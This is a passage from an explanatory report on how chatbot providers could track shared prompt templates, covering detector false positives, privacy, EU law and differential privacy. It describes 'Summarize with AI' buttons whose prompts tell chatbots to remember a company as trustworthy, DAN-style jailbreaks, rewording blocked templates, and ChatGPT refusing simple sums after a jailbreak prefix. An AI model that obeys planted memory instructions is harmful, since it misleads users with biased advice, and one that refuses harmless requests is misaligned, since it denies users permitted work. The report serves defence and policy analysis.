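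Anthropic still uses Clio, now called Anthropic Insights. In spring 2026, it let three outside groups, from Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluation organisation METR, design studies of roughly 250,000 conversations each. The groups studied how people work with Claude, how people feel while using it and how much time it saves programmers. None of the studies was about copied prompts, but an outside group could presumably propose a study of them if Anthropic expands the programme.

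### The prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons

In February, Microsoft (2026) described a prompt family that it had tracked without counting anyone's chats. Some company websites have a "Summarize with AI" button that links to the visitor's chatbot with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary of the page, but it also tells the chatbot to remember the company as a trustworthy source. If the chatbot saves this instruction in its memory, later conversations include it in their context, and a person who asks for a software recommendation weeks later may get a biased answer.

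These prompts spread without users copying them, and most visitors probably never read the full text. Microsoft's researchers found them by examining links to chatbots in 60 days of email traffic. They identified 50 distinct prompts from 31 real businesses in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. The researchers traced the prompts to freely available tools that website owners use to add such buttons, which explains why so many unrelated companies gave chatbots similar instructions.

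Microsoft's count is good evidence that companies were trying this, but much weaker evidence that it worked. Microsoft didn't report how many people clicked the links or how often a chatbot's recommendations changed. Its examples of serious harm, such as a business that fails after bad investment advice, are hypothetical. It also found that the prompts' effects varied between chatbots and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour reported earlier.

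In response, Microsoft described filters and other protections in its chatbot, Copilot, told users how to find and delete suspicious memories, and published search queries that security teams can run on their organisation's email and messages. The queries match chatbot links with words such as "remember" or "cite" in the prompt. They would also match a harmless link with a prompt to write a summary and cite sources, and a company that reads the queries can avoid those words.

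Microsoft could use email to find these prompts because they are contained in links. There is no link to find when someone copies a prompt from a TikTok video and pastes it into a chatbot.

### What a provider could learn

A finding about one popular template applies to many conversations. Anyone who tested the Blockman Go template, for example, would have learned something about 6% of the conversations in WildChat.

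A good test would ask the same questions many times with and without the template. It would also include a plain request for what the template asks for, which Lopez's test of spiral seeds lacked. For templates that rely on memory, staff would need to invent users with histories. Once staff have the template, they can do this without reading any real conversations.

Some effects take too long to show up in a test like this. If a seed does harm only after weeks of conversation, a provider would have to follow real users to detect it. People who paste seeds probably differ in many ways from people who don't, so comparing the two groups wouldn't isolate the seed's effect. The provider could solve this by changing how the model responds to the seed for a random half of the people who paste it. But that would be an experiment on users' mental health, which would be hard to justify without their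 consent.

Tracking could also give early warning, but this conflicts with the rules that protect privacy. Tucker-Ray and colleagues dropped every cluster with fewer than 50 conversations. If a provider samples one conversation in 100 and follows the same rule, a template needs about 5,000 uses before it appears in the results. A template that begins with 10 uses a week and doubles every week would take nine weeks to reach a total of 5,000 uses. Looking at every conversation or lowering the minimum would reveal it sooner, but would also expose smaller groups of users. An early warning also helps only if the company acts on it, and X took ten days to restrict Grok's images even though anyone could see them.

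### When most of the flags are wrong

Suppose 0.5% of 1,000,000 conversations use a harmful template family. A detector catches 95% of these 5,000 and wrongly flags 1% of the other 995,000.

Correct flags: 0.95 × 5,000 = 4,750

False flags: 0.01 × 995,000 = 9,950

Share of flags that are correct: 4,750 / 14,700 ≈ 32%

About two-thirds of the detector's flags are wrong, even though it sounds accurate, because harmless conversations far outnumber harmful ones and so give it many more chances to make mistakes.

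This needn't spoil a count. If p is the true share of conversations that use the family and f is the share the detector flags, then

f = 0.95p + 0.01(1 − p)

and therefore

p = (f − 0.01) / 0.94

The detector flagged 1.47% of the conversations, so p is 0.0047 / 0.94 = 0.005, or 0.5%, which is correct. The provider doesn't need to know which flags were wrong to calculate this.

The provider needs to know how often the detector makes mistakes, so staff would have to check a random sample of conversations from time to time. If the detector actually flagged 1.2% of harmless conversations and the provider assumed 1%, its estimate would be 0.71% instead of 0.5%. Trends are easier to measure. If the family's use doubled and the error rates stayed the same, the number of flags would rise from 14,700 to 19,400, so the provider could see the growth even if its estimate of the total was somewhat wrong.

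Banning the user behind every flagged conversation would do far more damage. If each conversation came from a different person, the provider would ban 9,950 people who had never used the template, about two for every person who had.

Human review would prevent many of these mistakes, but checking 14,700 flags at two minutes per conversation would take 490 hours. Reviewers would also read 9,950 private conversations that had nothing to do with the template, which would intrude on users' privacy even if nobody were banned.

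The provider could wait until it had flagged the same person twice, but detectors tend to repeat their mistakes. If the errors were independent, the chance of flagging both of two harmless conversations would be 1 in 10,000. However, Tamkin and colleagues found that Anthropic's safety classifiers often flagged the combat statistics of *Dungeons & Dragons* characters as harmful, so someone who plays every week could be flagged every week.

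Matching the exact text of a long template is much more reliable. If it wrongly flagged one harmless conversation in 10,000, about 98% of the flags would be correct. But the provider would still know only that the user had pasted the text, not why. People also paste jailbreak prompts out of curiosity, to test them, or to get a livelier imitation of a writer such as Ernest Hemingway.

Warnings fall between counts and bans. An unnecessary warning does little harm, but if two out of three are unnecessary, people will soon ignore them all. A provider could avoid this by attaching useful information to the template instead of an accusation. Someone who asks ChatGPT for the most ridiculous question they asked all year could see a note that ChatGPT remembers only some of their conversations. The note would be just as true for someone who came up with the question themselves.

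### Role-play, rewording and moving elsewhere

Critics of tracking can point out that software often mistakes fiction for abuse. Anthropic acknowledges a related problem with Clio's cluster descriptions. Clio's instructions slightly favour descriptions of clearly harmful behaviour, and Claude tends to name a problem even when it is minor, so it may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". A popular character card for a murderous pirate could easily get an alarming label.

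The best reply is that the provider should judge a template by testing it. Staff could run the pirate card and see whether the pirate threatens other characters or encourages users to hurt themselves. Testing would help with widely used cards, but not with private stories that only one person has written.

A more practical objection is that if a provider blocks a template, people can edit it until it works again. Text matching can handle this to some extent because most people make small changes or none, and even the jailbreak prompts of 2023 changed slowly. But determined users can reword a template more heavily and then share the new version with everyone else.

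Changing how the model behaves can make rewording less useful. If Copilot never saved an instruction that arrived in a link, it wouldn't matter how a company phrased the prompt behind its button. Making a model less inclined to flatter people would help whichever self-insight prompt they used. Tracking would help the provider find the behaviour to change, and the model wouldn't have to recognise the template.

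A change aimed at particular wording can also affect harmless requests. For example, ChatGPT refused to do simple sums because a known jailbreak prompt came before them. Providers should therefore test the change on harmless requests as well before releasing it.

Some people will respond to tracking by moving to closed groups, as some DAN users did to avoid detection. This would make the prompts harder for outside researchers to study, but the provider would still see them, because someone who finds a prompt on a private Discord server still has to paste it into the chatbot. To avoid tracking, they would need to switch to a service that doesn't track prompts or run a model on their own computer. Those who leave will probably include some of the people the provider most wanted to find, along with others who dislike being watched.

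### Watching lawful speech

Most people who paste a template do nothing wrong. A campaign group, for example, might post a prompt to help its supporters write to their representatives about a new road. A provider that can count copies of a jailbreak prompt can also count copies of this one. If it records which accounts pasted the prompt, it has a list of the campaign's supporters that a government or an employer might want.

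Supporters of tracking can reply that providers already hold the conversations and run classifiers on them, so a monthly total adds little to what providers know about any individual. Providers can also delete the record of which accounts contributed to the total after calculating it.

This is a good defence of counting, but it depends on the company keeping its promises. Anthropic's two versions of Clio use much the same technology but differ in their rules about minimum sizes and who can see the results. *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* tells users about both versions, so they can at least know that the second one exists. Tamkin and colleagues recognise that someone could misuse a system like this to interfere with civil liberties, and that users might find it invasive even if nobody misuses it. Their safeguards include limits on access and on how long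 the company keeps data, and Clio doesn't support analysis by location.

People may also change what they ask if they think someone is keeping track, even if the provider only keeps counts. None of the companies has published evidence on whether this happens. The risk seems greatest for subjects such as health and sex, which people may have brought to a chatbot because they didn't want to tell anyone.

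Providers could reasonably count all large template families without linking them to accounts, and make that link only when tests have shown that a family causes serious harm. The campaign's supporters would then appear only as a number. This limit would also rule out some investigations that a safety team might want, since a network of spam accounts can look harmless until someone examines the accounts.

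### Telling other companies and the public

Providers have good reason to share what they find, because users take templates from one chatbot to another. The best DAN-style prompts worked on several companies' models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that people who abuse AI may use different models for different parts of an operation. Companies already exchange some information about serious crime. OpenAI began investigating a Cambodian scam network after a lead from WhatsApp, and later passed its own signals to industry partners and authorities, according to OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026).

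If Reddit and OpenAI shared data, they could also match Reddit's records of where a prompt spread with OpenAI's records of its use, and estimate how many uses each post causes.

If a provider mistakenly adds the pirate card to a shared blocklist, the card's users could lose the character on every chatbot at once, and an appeal to one company wouldn't necessarily reach the others. Companies also have different rules, so a sexual story that breaks Anthropic's policy may be fine on a service for adults. It would be safer to share the template and the test results and let each company decide what to do. Sharing the names of people who used the template would be much harder to justify, except in cases like the scam network.

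Warning the public about a harmful template can also advertise it. In Tensor Trust, players readily reused attacks they had seen succeed, although many also repaired their own defences. Publishing the template's full text would help people misuse it as well as recognise it.

Anthropic gave the three outside groups most of the clusters that described misuse, but removed or altered those that described how people got around its safeguards. These made up between 1.8% and 3.3% of the clusters it reviewed in each study, and it told the researchers why it had withheld them. A provider could likewise publish a harmful template's effect and approximate number of uses without its wording. Outsiders would then have to take the provider's word for the test results unless some trusted researchers could see the text and repeat the test.

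### What European law requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to information about an identified or identifiable person. According to the law firm Slaughter and May, a company deciding whether someone is identifiable has to consider every method that people are reasonably likely to use to identify them, taking into account the cost and the available technology. The GDPR clearly covers conversations linked to an account. A provider may analyse them only if it has a legal basis, such as a legitimate interest that its users' rights don't override. Stricter rules apply to information about health, sex life and political opinions, all of which come up in chats.

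Truly anonymous statistics fall outside the GDPR. Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026) reports that on 7 July the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national privacy authorities, adopted draft guidelines on anonymisation for public consultation. The EDPB (2026) proposes three criteria. Under No Record Isolation, the data must not contain a combination of details unique to one person. Under No Linkage, nobody should be able to match the data to other information about the same person. Under No Inference, the data must not support a specific conclusion about an individual.

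Totals can fail these criteria too. In an example from the law firm Freshfields, a company publishes the total salary of its six engineers, €550,000. Anyone who knows that five of them earn €480,000 between them can work out that the sixth earns €70,000. A provider could similarly reveal one country's number of users by publishing a template's total and the numbers for every other country. Failing one of the criteria doesn't automatically make the data personal, but the provider would have to investigate further.

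The GDPR limits what providers can do with conversations, while the Digital Services Act may require them to disclose more. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced in *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* that it had designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" and Reddit a "very large online platform". By January 2027, both must assess and reduce the risks they pose to minors, users' mental well-being and elections, among other things.

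It is unclear how much of ChatGPT this covers. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026) notes that the Commission designated ChatGPT as a search engine, and that many people use it without searching the web. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that the chat function could count as a "related system", which OpenAI would have to include in its risk assessment. If the Commission agrees, OpenAI might have to consider a template that had a serious effect on many users' mental health. Neither the announcement nor their analysis mentions a duty to track templates.

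The same law lets researchers vetted by regulators request data from OpenAI to study such risks, and they could presumably ask Reddit for the corresponding posts. Other researchers have a right only to publicly accessible data, which would exclude private chats. The right may also be hard to use, as the researchers who asked X for data on Grok found.

The EU also has a code of practice for companies that make general-purpose AI models, which the European Commission describes as voluntary. Its safety chapter includes monitoring models after release, but applies only to makers of the most advanced models.

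### What providers could safely publish

The number of times people used a very popular template is among the safest figures to publish. Google's study used a technique called differential privacy, which adds random noise to the results so that no single conversation can affect them much. In its simplest form, the guarantee is that for any possible result,

P(result with the conversation) ≤ e^ε × P(result without it)

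A smaller ε gives more privacy. Tucker-Ray and colleagues kept the total ε for all their published statistics to at most 0.04. Since e^0.04 is about 1.04, including any one conversation could make any result at most about 4% more likely.

If a provider applied an ε of 0.04 to a single count, the standard method would change it by about 1/0.04 = 25 on average. That is negligible for a template with 200,000 uses, but the published figure for one with 60 uses could be 35 or 85. Differential privacy therefore suits popular templates, which are also the ones the public has most reason to know about. The guarantee is weaker for someone who used the template many times, because each conversation increases that person's possible effect on the published count. Including 50 conversations from one person could make a given result up to e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely, so the provider should also limit how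 many conversations it counts per person.

Written descriptions pose a greater privacy risk than numbers. Tamkin and colleagues thought it would be difficult to give a formal privacy guarantee for text as detailed as Clio's, so they relied on several layers of protection instead. *Urania* (2025), which introduced the method behind Google's study, obtains such a guarantee by having a model write summaries from keywords selected with a privacy-preserving method.

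The difference matters because researchers disagree about how safe Clio's summaries are. Anthropic gave privacy specialists at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from the clusters it planned to release, and they couldn't. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) attacked a local copy of Clio and recovered the medical history from up to 65% of a set of invented medical chats. Anthropic considers such attacks possible but far too difficult to be worth the effort, while Annamalai and colleagues think only formal guarantees are enough. In the meantime, *CanaryBench* (2026) recommends removing personal details both automatically and by hand, and applying differential privacy to the numbers.

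The Imperial team linked one cluster to a popular open-source project because the description had kept some of the project's distinctive phrases. Anthropic doesn't count this as a breach of privacy, since it identified a tool and not a person, but plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. A description of a template family could be traced in the same way if a reader searched for an unusual phrase and found the Reddit post it came from. If 100,000 people had used the template, this would reveal nothing about any one of them, but it could bring unwanted attention to the person who wrote the post.

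A harmless template that is already public should be safe to print as long as the provider removes whatever users put in the gaps. Small families are riskier to publish. The ritual message that one user pasted into many conversations to bring back a persona could look like a popular template, and publishing it would expose that person's private life. A provider should set its minimum for publication by the number of separate users as well as the number of copies.
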